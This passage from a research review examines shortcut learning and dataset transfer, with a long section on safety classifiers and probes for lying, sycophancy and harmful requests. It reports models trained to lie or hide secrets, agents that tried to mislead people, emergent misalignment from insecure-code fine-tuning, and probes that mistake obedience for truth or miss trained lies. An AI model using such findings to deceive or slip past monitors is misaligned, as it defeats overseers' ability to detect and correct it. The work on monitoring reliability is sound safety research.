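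Versions of RoBERTa pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words were compared with the public version, which had seen about 30 billion. Models with little pretraining could already detect the grammatical features but still relied on the superficial ones. Only the public version preferred the grammatical features with some regularity. A failed transfer therefore doesn't show that a model is unable to use the task feature. Replacing 0.1% to 1% of the training data with examples where only the task feature predicts the label shows how strongly the model relies on the superficial feature.

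### Planting a shortcut

Another approach is to add a shortcut to the training data on purpose. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* did this with nine patterns, each affecting 10% or 90% of the training data. It compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good answers, with two methods that learn from good and bad answers, DPO and KTO. With three sizes of Llama, this made 162 trained models. The table gives average accuracy for five of the patterns, first with 10% and then with 90% of the data affected:

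| Planted pattern | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: the preferred reply is "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Reading: the answer is never in the first 30% of the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Reading: correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Maths: correct answers contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
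| Maths: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |

The first pattern did the most damage, but it is not a subtle shortcut. If "no answer" is correct for nine in ten training examples, a model can learn to give that response regardless of the question.

The stable scores are harder to interpret because a model could add an unnecessary date to every answer without making any answer wrong. The study measured accuracy but didn't count how many answers contained dates, which would have shown whether the models learned to do this.

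Planting a pattern can also change the questions in other ways. One maths question has an added instruction to divide the result by 20 so that the answer falls between 1 and 5. Practice with this extra step might explain why supervised fine-tuning did better with more of this data. The comparison also didn't include a version without a planted pattern, so it can't show how much harm the 10% level had already done.

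#### Sentence structure as a shortcut

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) created a spurious correlation that is easier to test. They sorted pairs from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France, by type of fact (country, occupation, genre and so on) and gave each type its own sentence structure, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. Every sentence meant only that the two things were related, so its meaning didn't indicate the type of fact.

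After fine-tuning OLMo-2 models on 21,606 examples, they tested each pair in its own type's structure and in another type's. The structures mean nearly the same thing, so a model that had simply learned the facts should do equally well with both. These are the accuracies for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Wording | Own structure | Another type's structure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact training wording | 0.92 | 0.51 |
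| Key words replaced by synonyms | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The other rows help explain the fall from 0.92 to 0.51. If the model had memorised whole sentences, synonyms would have lowered its score. If it had only memorised that Paris goes with France, it would have done well in both columns. The score for antonyms suggests that the model doesn't attend to meaning, because a model that did shouldn't give the usual answer when the sentence no longer makes sense.

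Shaib and colleagues conclude that the model relied on sentence structure. But under their scheme, such a model should also do well on random words arranged in the same structure, and it scored only 0.22. It probably also needed some of the familiar words. Size didn't help, since the 13-billion-parameter model fell from 0.94 to 0.40.

They also looked for the same shortcut in models that others had trained. For each question, they counted a wording as "in-domain" if the model answered it correctly and "cross-domain" if it didn't. On a sentiment dataset, OLMo-2 7B scored 0.85 with synonyms of the first group and 0.48 with synonyms of the second. This evidence is weaker because a model tends to do worse on close variants of wordings it got wrong, whatever the reason, so the method would produce a gap even without the shortcut.

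#### Using a planted shortcut to check a transfer test

Planting a shortcut of known strength in the training data can show whether a transfer experiment would detect it. A researcher could add a harmless marker word to 95% of the positive examples in dataset A and 5% of the negative ones, retrain the model, and test it on dataset B, which doesn't contain the marker. If the transfer score stays the same, either the model didn't use the marker or the test can't detect that it did. Adding the marker to negative examples in B would distinguish these two cases, because a model that relies on the marker would start classifying those examples as positive.

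Planting a shortcut in the training data shows what a model can learn, but it doesn't show which features the model learned from the original data. Natural shortcuts may be subtler than a marker word, and a dataset may contain many of them.

### Finding words that nobody suspected

Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, search for shortcut words automatically, in three steps:

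1. Run a fine-tuned BERT model on a dataset and rank words by how much attention the model gives them when it classifies a text.
2. Run the same model on a second dataset and look for words that rank high in the first but low in the second. "Great" should matter in any collection of reviews, while "Spielberg" matters only for films.
3. Replace each remaining word with near-synonyms. If accuracy hardly changes, treat the word as genuine.

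The third step is needed because some words that genuinely indicate sentiment are specific to one subject. "Delicious" is useful for judging a restaurant review but has almost no bearing on a film review, so the second step wrongly flags it as a shortcut. Replacing a word with a similar one is more likely to change the model's prediction if the word is a real shortcut. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

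Crowd workers judged whether each of the top 50 words really determined the sentiment. The share they considered shortcuts rose at most steps:

| Dataset | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

These figures measure whether a word ought to matter, and only indirectly whether the model depended on it. A test with a known answer is more convincing. Other researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from a set of biographies, so that gender predicted the job. The method's top 50 words for this dataset included 9 of 12 gendered words listed in advance.

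The method can identify words that may explain a drop in transfer, and retraining without them shows how much they matter. Wang and colleagues hid the shortcut words during training and measured transfer again. Accuracy on film reviews after training on kitchen reviews rose from 71.5% to 72.8%, and accuracy in the other five transfer directions changed by about one point or less. So either these words explain little of the drop, or the model relied on substitutes for them.

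Comparing datasets can't expose a shortcut that both contain. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) points out that datasets usually share shortcuts when their annotators followed similar instructions. SNLI and MultiNLI, for example, share the negation shortcut. The method also handles only single words, and attention may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

#### Checking words within one dataset

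In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) test whether models use individual words as shortcuts, using only ordinary held-out data. In SNLI's training set, "nobody" appears in 2,368 contradictions and 13 pairs with other labels. A model that relies on the word should be more accurate on test pairs containing "nobody" when they are contradictions than when they aren't. The researchers pooled the 50 words most strongly tied to each label and tested whether chance could explain the difference in accuracy. For RoBERTa models trained on SNLI or on Quora question pairs, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

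Pairs with an unusual label may also be harder for other reasons, which a transfer matrix can help check. If a model trained on a dataset without the suspected link shows the same gap on the same pairs, the gap is more likely due to difficulty than to the link.

Serrano and colleagues then reweighted the training examples to weaken thousands of links between words and labels at once. The retrained models were somewhat less biased, but strong evidence of bias remained. The new weights had strengthened the links between two-word phrases and labels, and the models could use those instead. So if removing one cue leaves a transfer score unchanged, the model may have switched to another cue that carries the same information.

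### Minimally edited test pairs

Editing test examples by hand avoids comparing texts that differ in many ways. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to test examples, usually ones that changed the correct label. In a sentence about an astronaut's career, for instance, replacing "once she was picked" with "before she was picked" reverses the order of two events. Most accidental patterns in the sentence stay the same, so a model that relies on them will give the same answer to both versions and get one wrong.

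A useful score is consistency, the share of groups in which the model gets every example right. Suppose each group has an original example and an edited one with the opposite label. A model that ignores the edited part gets 50% accuracy and 0% consistency. Random guessing also gets 50% accuracy, but 25% consistency.

Gardner and colleagues built such groups of edited examples for ten datasets, and performance fell by up to 25%. One person could often write a thousand examples in about a week. If a model transfers well but has low consistency on the target's groups, the two datasets probably share a shortcut. But high consistency can't confirm that a model has learned the task, as Gardner and colleagues stress, because nobody can write every possible edit.

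#### Removing the cue and keeping the label

Edits that change the label show whether a model responds to what matters, but identifying the cue it used instead requires removing a suspected cue without changing the label. Ravuru and Srivastava automated this with language models. One model proposes patterns in the training texts and writes a short piece of code to check for each. Statistical tests then remove patterns with no reliable link to a label. Another model edits each remaining pattern out of individual examples, and a third checks that the label still holds. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls, the classifier was relying on the pattern.

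Of ten patterns tested from MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same data. The patterns associated with contradiction that BERT used did not affect RoBERTa. In a sentiment task, the method found patterns linked to the labels but none that the model used. A correlation in the dataset is therefore not enough to explain a failed transfer, and an explanation that is right for one model may be wrong for another.

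The search can miss a pattern that the first language model doesn't propose or can't express as a simple check. If an example contains several suspected patterns, the edits remove them together by default, so an effect attributed to one pattern may be partly due to another.

### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

The methods so far look for shortcuts in text. GRASP, which Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, looks for them in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights:

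1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the usual way.
2. For each set of weights, find the single direction that accounts for most of the change.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model, start again from the pretrained one, and remove that direction from every update.

If an update were the vector (3, 4) and the suspected direction were (1, 0), the model would receive only (0, 4). The real updates are matrices. With *g* as the update and *u* and *v* as the unit vectors that define the direction, the rule is:

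new *g* = *g* − (*u*ᵀ*gv*) *uv*ᵀ

GRASP assumes that the strongest direction is the spurious one, because an accidental property shared by every training example should push the weights the same way each time, while the many parts of a complex task push in different directions. Under these assumptions, and with enough data, the match between the direction GRASP finds and the spurious one is at least 1 − 2*R*/√*r*, where 1 is a perfect match. Here *R* is the strength of the task's push relative to the spurious one, and *r* is the number of directions the task spreads over. The bound is 0.9 when *R* is 0.2 and *r* is 16, but it is zero, and so guarantees nothing, when *R* is 1 and *r* is 4.

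Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on three datasets that change a model's behavior beyond the subject they cover. Fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws, for example, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

| Training data | Unwanted effect | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers elsewhere | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
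| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers elsewhere | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | Right-leaning answers on other topics | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

In the third test, the untuned model gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time, so GRASP removed a little over half of the drift. The paper counts the higher task score as an improvement, but the untuned model scored 1.69, so both kinds of fine-tuning made the financial advice worse.

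None of these tests measured transfer between two datasets for the same task, but GRASP could help interpret such a test. If removing the direction lowers the in-domain score and raises the transfer score, the direction probably encoded a property specific to the source dataset. GRASP doesn't identify that property, so the researcher would still have to examine the examples whose predicted labels changed.

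The assumptions may also fail for ordinary classification. In the toy case with datasets A and B, the shortcut and the task feature each link one property to the label in a simple way. Neither spreads over many directions, so the strongest direction could belong to either, and GRASP might remove the task feature and leave the shortcut.

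## How well do safety classifiers transfer between datasets?

Developers use classifiers to flag lying, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and harmful requests, but examples of the cases that matter most are rarely available for training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that researchers lack examples of highly capable models with misaligned goals, so they stage them, for instance by instructing a model to lie. If every staged lie begins with the same kind of instruction, a classifier can learn to detect the instruction rather than the lie, and miss a model that lies without being told to.

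A transfer test can miss a spurious correlation if both datasets were built the same way. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained to detect lies about geography, science or history, with 12 facts per subject, had an AUROC of 1.0 in all six transfers between subjects. But every lie came from a prompt that proposed a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to tell these prompts apart.

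### GENIES and the persona problem

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, studied transfer in reward models, which score answers and help train other models. They gave LLaMA-30B a new final layer that outputs one score, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 650 examples from a source dataset. On the target dataset, the model had to score the better of two answers higher, so guessing would get 50%.

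They built 69 pairs of source and target, which they call distribution shifts, and kept 15 as a benchmark:

| What changes | Shifts in the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Subject or skill | Maths to judging online arguments; pattern puzzles to US history; general instructions to pattern puzzles; general instructions to ranking puzzles |
| Difficulty or quality | Easy to hard instructions; easy to hard code; poor to good answers |
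| Form | History textbook to historical fiction; English to Spanish answers |
| Which answer is better | Shorter to longer; correct to deliberately wrong, as the instruction asks |
| A human tendency conflicts with the instruction | General instructions to tests of common misconceptions, sycophancy, self-preservation and reward-seeking |

The benchmark consists of shifts chosen because ordinary fine-tuning transferred badly on them, so it exaggerates how often transfer fails. In the full set they were chosen from, some models transferred well. For example, one fine-tuned on Python problems scored 84% on US history.

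The untrained baseline chooses the answer to which the pretrained model assigns the higher probability. *Differential elicitation* is the gain over this baseline, divided by the score of a model trained on the target. LoRA averaged 4% on the 15 shifts, about 8% of the 48% it would have reached by matching the target-trained models. The best method, which compares average activations for good and bad answers without changing the model's weights, reached 12%, a quarter of that 48%.

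After training on ordinary instructions, reward models often preferred an answer that broke the instruction if the prompt offered $100 for breaking it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to judge whether an answer fits a persona from internet text, rather than whether it follows the instruction. On the target examples, the fine-tuned model agreed 70% of the time with a baseline that picks the more probable answer, but chose the correct answer only 66% of the time.

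This doesn't establish the persona explanation. If the models had learned probability as a shortcut, they should have relied on it most after training on data where it worked best, but the researchers found only a weak correlation (0.2) between how well it worked in the training data and how much the models relied on it. They suggest that features common in pretraining data are easier to pick up, but call their evidence for this weak.

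Counterexamples helped in some cases. Replacing just six of the 650 training examples with target examples greatly improved the sycophancy result. But a model trained on data in which the shorter answer was always better kept preferring short answers even when a tenth of its training data came from the target.

### Probes for truth and deception

Early research on truth probes produced conflicting results. In 2023, several groups, including Marks and Tegmark, reported that probes trained on simple true and false statements transferred to other subjects. Others, including Levinstein and Herrmann, found cases where probes failed to transfer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile these results using probes on Llama-3.3-70B.

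Each probe was trained on one of five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. The probes scored above 0.95 AUROC in-domain and transferred well among the five kinds. They were also tested on sycophantic lies, in which the model changed its answer to a science question after a user who claimed expertise gave a different one. There they scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing. Some of these changes might not be lies, because a model could reasonably defer to an expert.

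Training one probe on all the datasets together gave good scores on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has a general truth direction that training on a single dataset fails to find. But a linear probe can also add together several directions that each work on one dataset. As with any mixed training data, good scores therefore don't show that the probe found a general direction.

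They also found that a measure of similarity between two probes almost perfectly predicts transfer (R² = 0.98). If *a* and *b* are the weights of the source and target probes, and Σ is the covariance of the target's activations, the similarity is:

*a*ᵀΣ*b* / √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

This measure is the correlation between the source and target probes' scores on the target data. The target probe separates its own labels almost perfectly, so a source probe whose scores correlate strongly with the target probe's must also do well. The measure helps describe a transfer result, but it can't replace the transfer test because it requires a probe trained on target labels.

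#### Truth or obedience?

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a problem similar to the one in GENIES. They asked models factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In the first test, each answer kept its own prompt, so the prompt alone revealed which answers were false. In the second, both answers followed the persona's prompt.

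A third test set truth against obedience. The model had to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compared "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, with "[11]". These are AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for five probes based on earlier work and a new one:

| Training data | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
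| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 129,776 replies that repeat or contradict their prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe: statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

All five older probes scored well in the first column. In the last column, they mostly ranked the obedient wrong answer as more truthful, including the probe with by far the most training data. The new probe's perfect score there is unsurprising, because its training data included cases where the true answer was disobedient. Its result under the persona prompt is better evidence, though the true answer goes against that prompt too. On another model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test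 almost perfectly but scored 0.17 under the persona prompt, so obedience can't be the only thing that probes confuse with truth.

#### From prompted lies to trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors of prompted lies also work on models fine-tuned to lie. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. Because a model trained to repeat a falsehood may have come to believe it, they kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it held the belief it denied.

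The median balanced accuracy of the "Did you lie?" probe was 0.81 when models were prompted to lie, but 0.65 when they were trained to lie. For a probe designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, it fell from 0.85 to 0.52, which is close to chance. But that probe's AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to score lies above honest answers, and much of the lost accuracy came from a decision threshold that no longer suited the data.

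Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that their probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues later found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

To test whether fine-tuning caused the failures, they also prompted models to hide the user's gender instead of fine-tuning them to do so. The Goldowsky-Dill probe was again near chance, so it performed poorly on this type of lie with or without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its earlier drop.

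#### More varied training data

One response is to train different probes for different kinds of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper limit, because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results.

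In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a combined set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples. Most of the falsehoods in this set contradict something earlier in the same transcript. The probes also detected false answers that models developed in China gave to politically sensitive questions, a kind of falsehood absent from the training set. AUROC on this test was at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. The researchers left out answers that their judge found neither clearly true nor clearly false, which made the test easier.

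On seven of Cooney and colleagues' hidden-secret models and a new one, five of the eight AUROCs were between 0.90 and 0.997. Comparing the probabilities the model assigned to an admission and a denial worked about as well, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908 for one of the new probes. The result therefore doesn't show that varied training data caused the apparent large improvement.

The probes also monitored AI agents well, and they improved as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts. Every smaller set drew equally on all 28 families, so the improvement came from more data rather than more variety.

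### Holding out whole datasets of harmful requests

Researchers often build classifiers for harmful requests by pooling many public datasets and splitting the pool at random, so the test examples come from the same datasets as the training examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* measured how much this inflates scores by training probes on all but one of 17 datasets and testing them on the one left out. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

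Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe can get the label right by recognising the dataset. That isn't the whole explanation, because the gap was 12.5 points on five datasets with both kinds of prompt. Four of the mixed datasets have official test sets, which makes it possible to estimate a recovered fraction from the published accuracies and label shares:

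| Dataset | Majority baseline | Dataset included in training | Dataset left out | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 43% |
| qualifire | 60% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 50% |
| deepset | 63% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 85% |
| safeguard | 70% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 96% |

The fractions are approximate because the two accuracies come from different samples of each dataset, and deepset's test set has only 116 prompts. But they vary enough that an average drop is a poor guide to how a probe will do on a particular new dataset.

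The overall AUROC may also exaggerate the loss. It pools scores from several probes, each trained with a different dataset left out, and the best threshold varied widely between them. A probe could rank its own test prompts well and still lower the pooled figure. Seven standard methods for improving transfer, including reweighting the data and removing directions that identify a dataset, changed overall results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

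#### Fine-tuned classifiers

The evidence on fine-tuned classifiers is less complete. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared a random split of nine sources with a split that held out five sources for testing. On the random split, a simple classifier based on word and character counts came within one point of a fine-tuned Gemma model's F1. On the held-out sources, every simple classifier scored below 0.43.

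A classifier that always answered "harmful" would have scored about 0.71 on the random split and about 0.98 on the held-out sources, because 97% of the prompts there are harmful. The simple classifiers confidently labelled 72% of the harmful prompts harmless. Some of these errors could come from a label mismatch, since the training sources focus on jailbreaks (attempts to bypass a model's safeguards), while some test sources consist of direct harmful requests.

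Passing a fifth of the held-out prompts to a small fine-tuned language model raised the combined system's F1 from 0.435 to 0.573. The fine-tuned model evidently recognised some prompts that the simple classifier missed, but the score is for both models together, so it doesn't measure how well the fine-tuned model transfers on its own.

In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) fine-tuned a text encoder on each of four datasets and tested it on the other three. Always predicting the most common label would be 51.8% to 63.4% accurate, depending on the dataset. Labelling a prompt by its distance from typical harmful and harmless examples was, on average over the 12 transfers, 1.59 percentage points more accurate than adding a trained classifier. In one dataset, the labels apply to a question together with its answer, so some transfers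 also changed what "harmful" means.

Released classifiers vary widely too. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested two fine-tuned detectors on its collection. One rarely flagged harmless prompts but missed many harmful ones, while the other caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that safety classifiers scored between 6.5 and 57.2 points lower on new prompts than on public benchmarks, possibly because some had been trained on the benchmarks.

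None of these studies shows whether probes or fine-tuned classifiers transfer better, because the two were trained on different data. GENIES came closer to a fair comparison, since it trained its activation-based method and LoRA on the same examples, but it tested reward models from 2023.

### Why safety features may lose to shortcuts

Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest of the 37 features in the 2026 experiment with Spanish code and English prose, so classifiers for them are especially likely to learn a shortcut instead.

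Making the lies more blatant did not always help. One model learned to separate emotional, false passages from unemotional, true ones. It then grouped an unemotional passage with the true ones even though every sentence in it was false, including a claim that underground clockwork engines cause the tides. Adding training examples that broke the link between two features usually helped, but most of the cases where it didn't involved safety features such as lying.

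All the safety features became stronger in fine-tuning when the model had 27 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion, with a large gain for harmfulness and smaller gains for the others. Prompts that named the intended feature also worked well at this size, even for lying. The benefits were generally weaker for probes. However, another model had written all the passages, so the experiment tested whether a model can learn to recognise false text, not whether a classifier can detect that model's own lies.

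### What remains unknown about natural cases

The test on political falsehoods is the closest of these to a natural case, because the falsehoods came from the developers' training rather than from an instruction to lie. But the researchers knew in advance which questions would produce them. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe their training data as largely artificial, and only one of its 28 families uses ordinary conversations. The persona experiments used single question-and-answer exchanges, whereas von Klinski and colleagues note that models often drift into false personas over long conversations. Nobody knows whether lies that emerge from ordinary training produce the same internal patterns as lies that researchers prompt or train a model to tell.

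Real incidents are starting to accumulate, including cases in 2026 where AI agents tried to mislead people. These incidents are a biased test set because they include only the cases that people or existing monitors noticed. A classifier could catch all of them and still miss a kind of deception that has gone unnoticed.

This is hard to fix when the behavior being detected is rare. Suppose one reply in 10,000 contains a lie, and a probe catches 73% of lies while flagging 1% of honest replies. In a million replies, it would flag 73 lies and about 10,000 honest replies, so fewer than 1% of the flagged replies would contain lies. To measure how many lies the probe misses, researchers would have to check replies it did not flag, and they would need to check about a million random replies to find 100 lies.

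## Can transfer show that a model understands a task?

A good transfer score can look like proof that a model understands its task. The argument has four steps:

1. A model trained on dataset A clearly beats the baseline on dataset B.
2. A and B are for the same task but share no shortcut.
3. So the model uses task features.
4. So it understands the task.

A researcher can measure whether the model beats the baseline. For this argument, it doesn't matter whether the model learned the task from A or in pretraining, as long as it hasn't memorised B's answers.

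Nobody can confirm that two datasets share no shortcut, because that would take a list of every pattern in both. Serrano and colleagues consider such a list extremely impractical, and sometimes impossible, to compile.

Even if the datasets share no shortcut, the model may use only a few of the features relevant to the task. An NLI model could find contradictions by looking for opposites such as "near" and "far" while ignoring who does what to whom. Opposites are relevant to the label, so this model could beat the baseline on both datasets while doing only a small part of what the task requires.

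### How much evidence a success provides

A successful transfer is evidence that a model uses task features only to the extent that a model relying on a shortcut would probably have failed. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of success for a model that uses task features, divided by the chance for a model that uses a shortcut. Suppose a researcher considers the two kinds of model equally likely before the test, and counts 80% accuracy on B as a success. In this invented example, the result depends on how B was made:

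| Dataset B | Chance of success with task features | Chance of success with a shortcut | Likelihood ratio | Probability of task features after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected in a different way from A | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| Written to the same instructions as A | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% |

The same score is strong evidence in the first row and weak evidence in the second. On the dataset with the same instructions, a failure would be more informative than a success. The chance of failure is 10% if the model uses task features and 40% if it uses a shortcut, so a failure would lower the probability that it uses task features from 50% to 20%. In practice, a failure can have other causes, such as a different label definition, which would weaken this evidence.

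Testing on more datasets helps only if they differ from each other. If B and a third dataset came from the same instructions, a shortcut that worked on B would almost certainly work on the third too, so the likelihood ratio for a second success would be close to 1.

Researchers can partly measure how likely a shortcut is to succeed by training models that can use only the shortcut. For example, the hypothesis-only network trained on SNLI beat guessing on MultiNLI but barely did so on JOCI, so success on JOCI would be better evidence that a model compares the two sentences. This method covers only known shortcuts. If a model using an unnoticed shortcut would have a 5% chance of succeeding, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.05 = 20, however carefully researchers rule out the known ones.

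### Is "spurious" well defined?

Whether two datasets share a shortcut depends on which correlations count as spurious, and researchers disagree about that. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found four common reasons for calling a correlation spurious:

| A correlation is spurious if... | Share of papers |
|---|---|
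| it fails on new data | 44% |
| it is irrelevant to the task | 36% |
| it is socially or ethically harmful | 28% |
| a human would not use it | 18% |

Some papers gave more than one reason. Only 4% used the statistical definition, in which a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other.

If "spurious" means "fails on new data", the argument from transfer becomes almost circular. Any pattern that still works on B is then not spurious with respect to B, so a successful transfer rules out shortcuts by definition, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with the task. The definition also can't require a pattern to work on all possible data, because, as Bell and Wang point out, every correlation fails on some imaginable dataset.

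If "spurious" means "irrelevant to the task", the argument is more interesting, but no statistical test can determine which correlations are spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives the example of restaurant reviews in which both "pizza" and "amazing" go with positive sentiment. The two correlations could be equally strong, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Telling the two correlations apart requires knowing what the words mean and what the task is.

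#### Irrelevant and necessary features

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) express this difference as two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature with something else that fits the sentence would change an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example without a given label would give it that label.

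A director's name in a film review scores low on both. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive with any other name in it, so the name should not affect a model's answer. A model that relies on the name will misclassify some negative reviews of films by famous directors.

Negation is different because it can be necessary for the correct label. "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise in which the differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. The word is not sufficient for the label, though, because many sentences containing "not" don't contradict their premises. A model should therefore use the word together with the rest of the sentence, and its mistake is only in relying on the word alone.

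Irrelevant and necessary features need different tests. A researcher can change an irrelevant feature and check that the model's answer stays the same, which *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls an invariance test. Changing a necessary feature often changes the correct answer, so the researcher has to keep that feature and change the words around it instead.

Joshi and colleagues divided MultiNLI into pairs with high and low word overlap, balanced the labels within each group, and trained RoBERTa-large on one group at a time. The model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap no longer predicted the label in its training data. When they instead divided the pairs by an irrelevant feature, a "!!" that they had added to the end of some pairs, transfer worked about equally well in both directions.

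They suggest that the overlap groups require different knowledge. With high overlap, a model may only need to know that "the whole week" means "the entire week". With low overlap, it may need to know that northern Canada is cold. If so, the model failed to transfer here without relying on any shortcut.

A model can score low on a test designed to expose a shortcut for reasons other than using the shortcut. On sentence pairs with high word overlap but no entailment, RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% in HANS and 93.6% in MultiNLI's held-out data. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives, so part of the model's low score may come from unfamiliar grammar instead of reliance on overlap.

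### Would removing every correlation help?

Building datasets without spurious correlations would make the argument from transfer safer. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. "Amazing" usually appears in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows that the reviewer may be negating it or being sarcastic. This view sets a strict standard, under which no single word in an ideal dataset would make any label more likely than another.

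Their analysis also shows how easily real data fall short. Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and annotators discard one in ten of the examples that pair a certain word with the label they don't expect. Among the remaining examples with that word, the share with the expected label rises from 50% to 1/(2 − 0.1) = 52.6%. The bias stays the same size if more data are collected in the same way, but it becomes easier to detect, with a z-score of 1.7 for 1,000 examples containing the word and 5.3 for 10,000.

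Models seem to pick up such mild correlations. Gardner and colleagues gave a model fine-tuned on SNLI one word at a time as its only input. Words strongly correlated with a label raised the predicted probability of that label by 8 to 15 points more than weakly correlated words did. But relying on how a word appeared in training is reasonable when that word is the only input, so the test doesn't show how much the word would matter in a full sentence.

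#### The case against balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words is too little and balancing everything is too much. They illustrate the first point with four training examples:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Every word appears once with each label, so no single word is informative. A model could still memorise the pairs of words, and it would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". To prevent this, the dataset would also have to balance pairs of words, then groups of three, and so on. But a whole text is also a combination of words, so balancing every combination would make each text appear equally often with every label, leaving nothing to learn from the dataset.

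Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some of these correlations are worth learning. If someone asks who the president of the United States is, the sensible answer is the current president, even though a question about 2019 or about a television series would have a different answer. People rarely state all the context, so a reader needs default assumptions. But they think models should not learn social stereotypes.

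#### Replies

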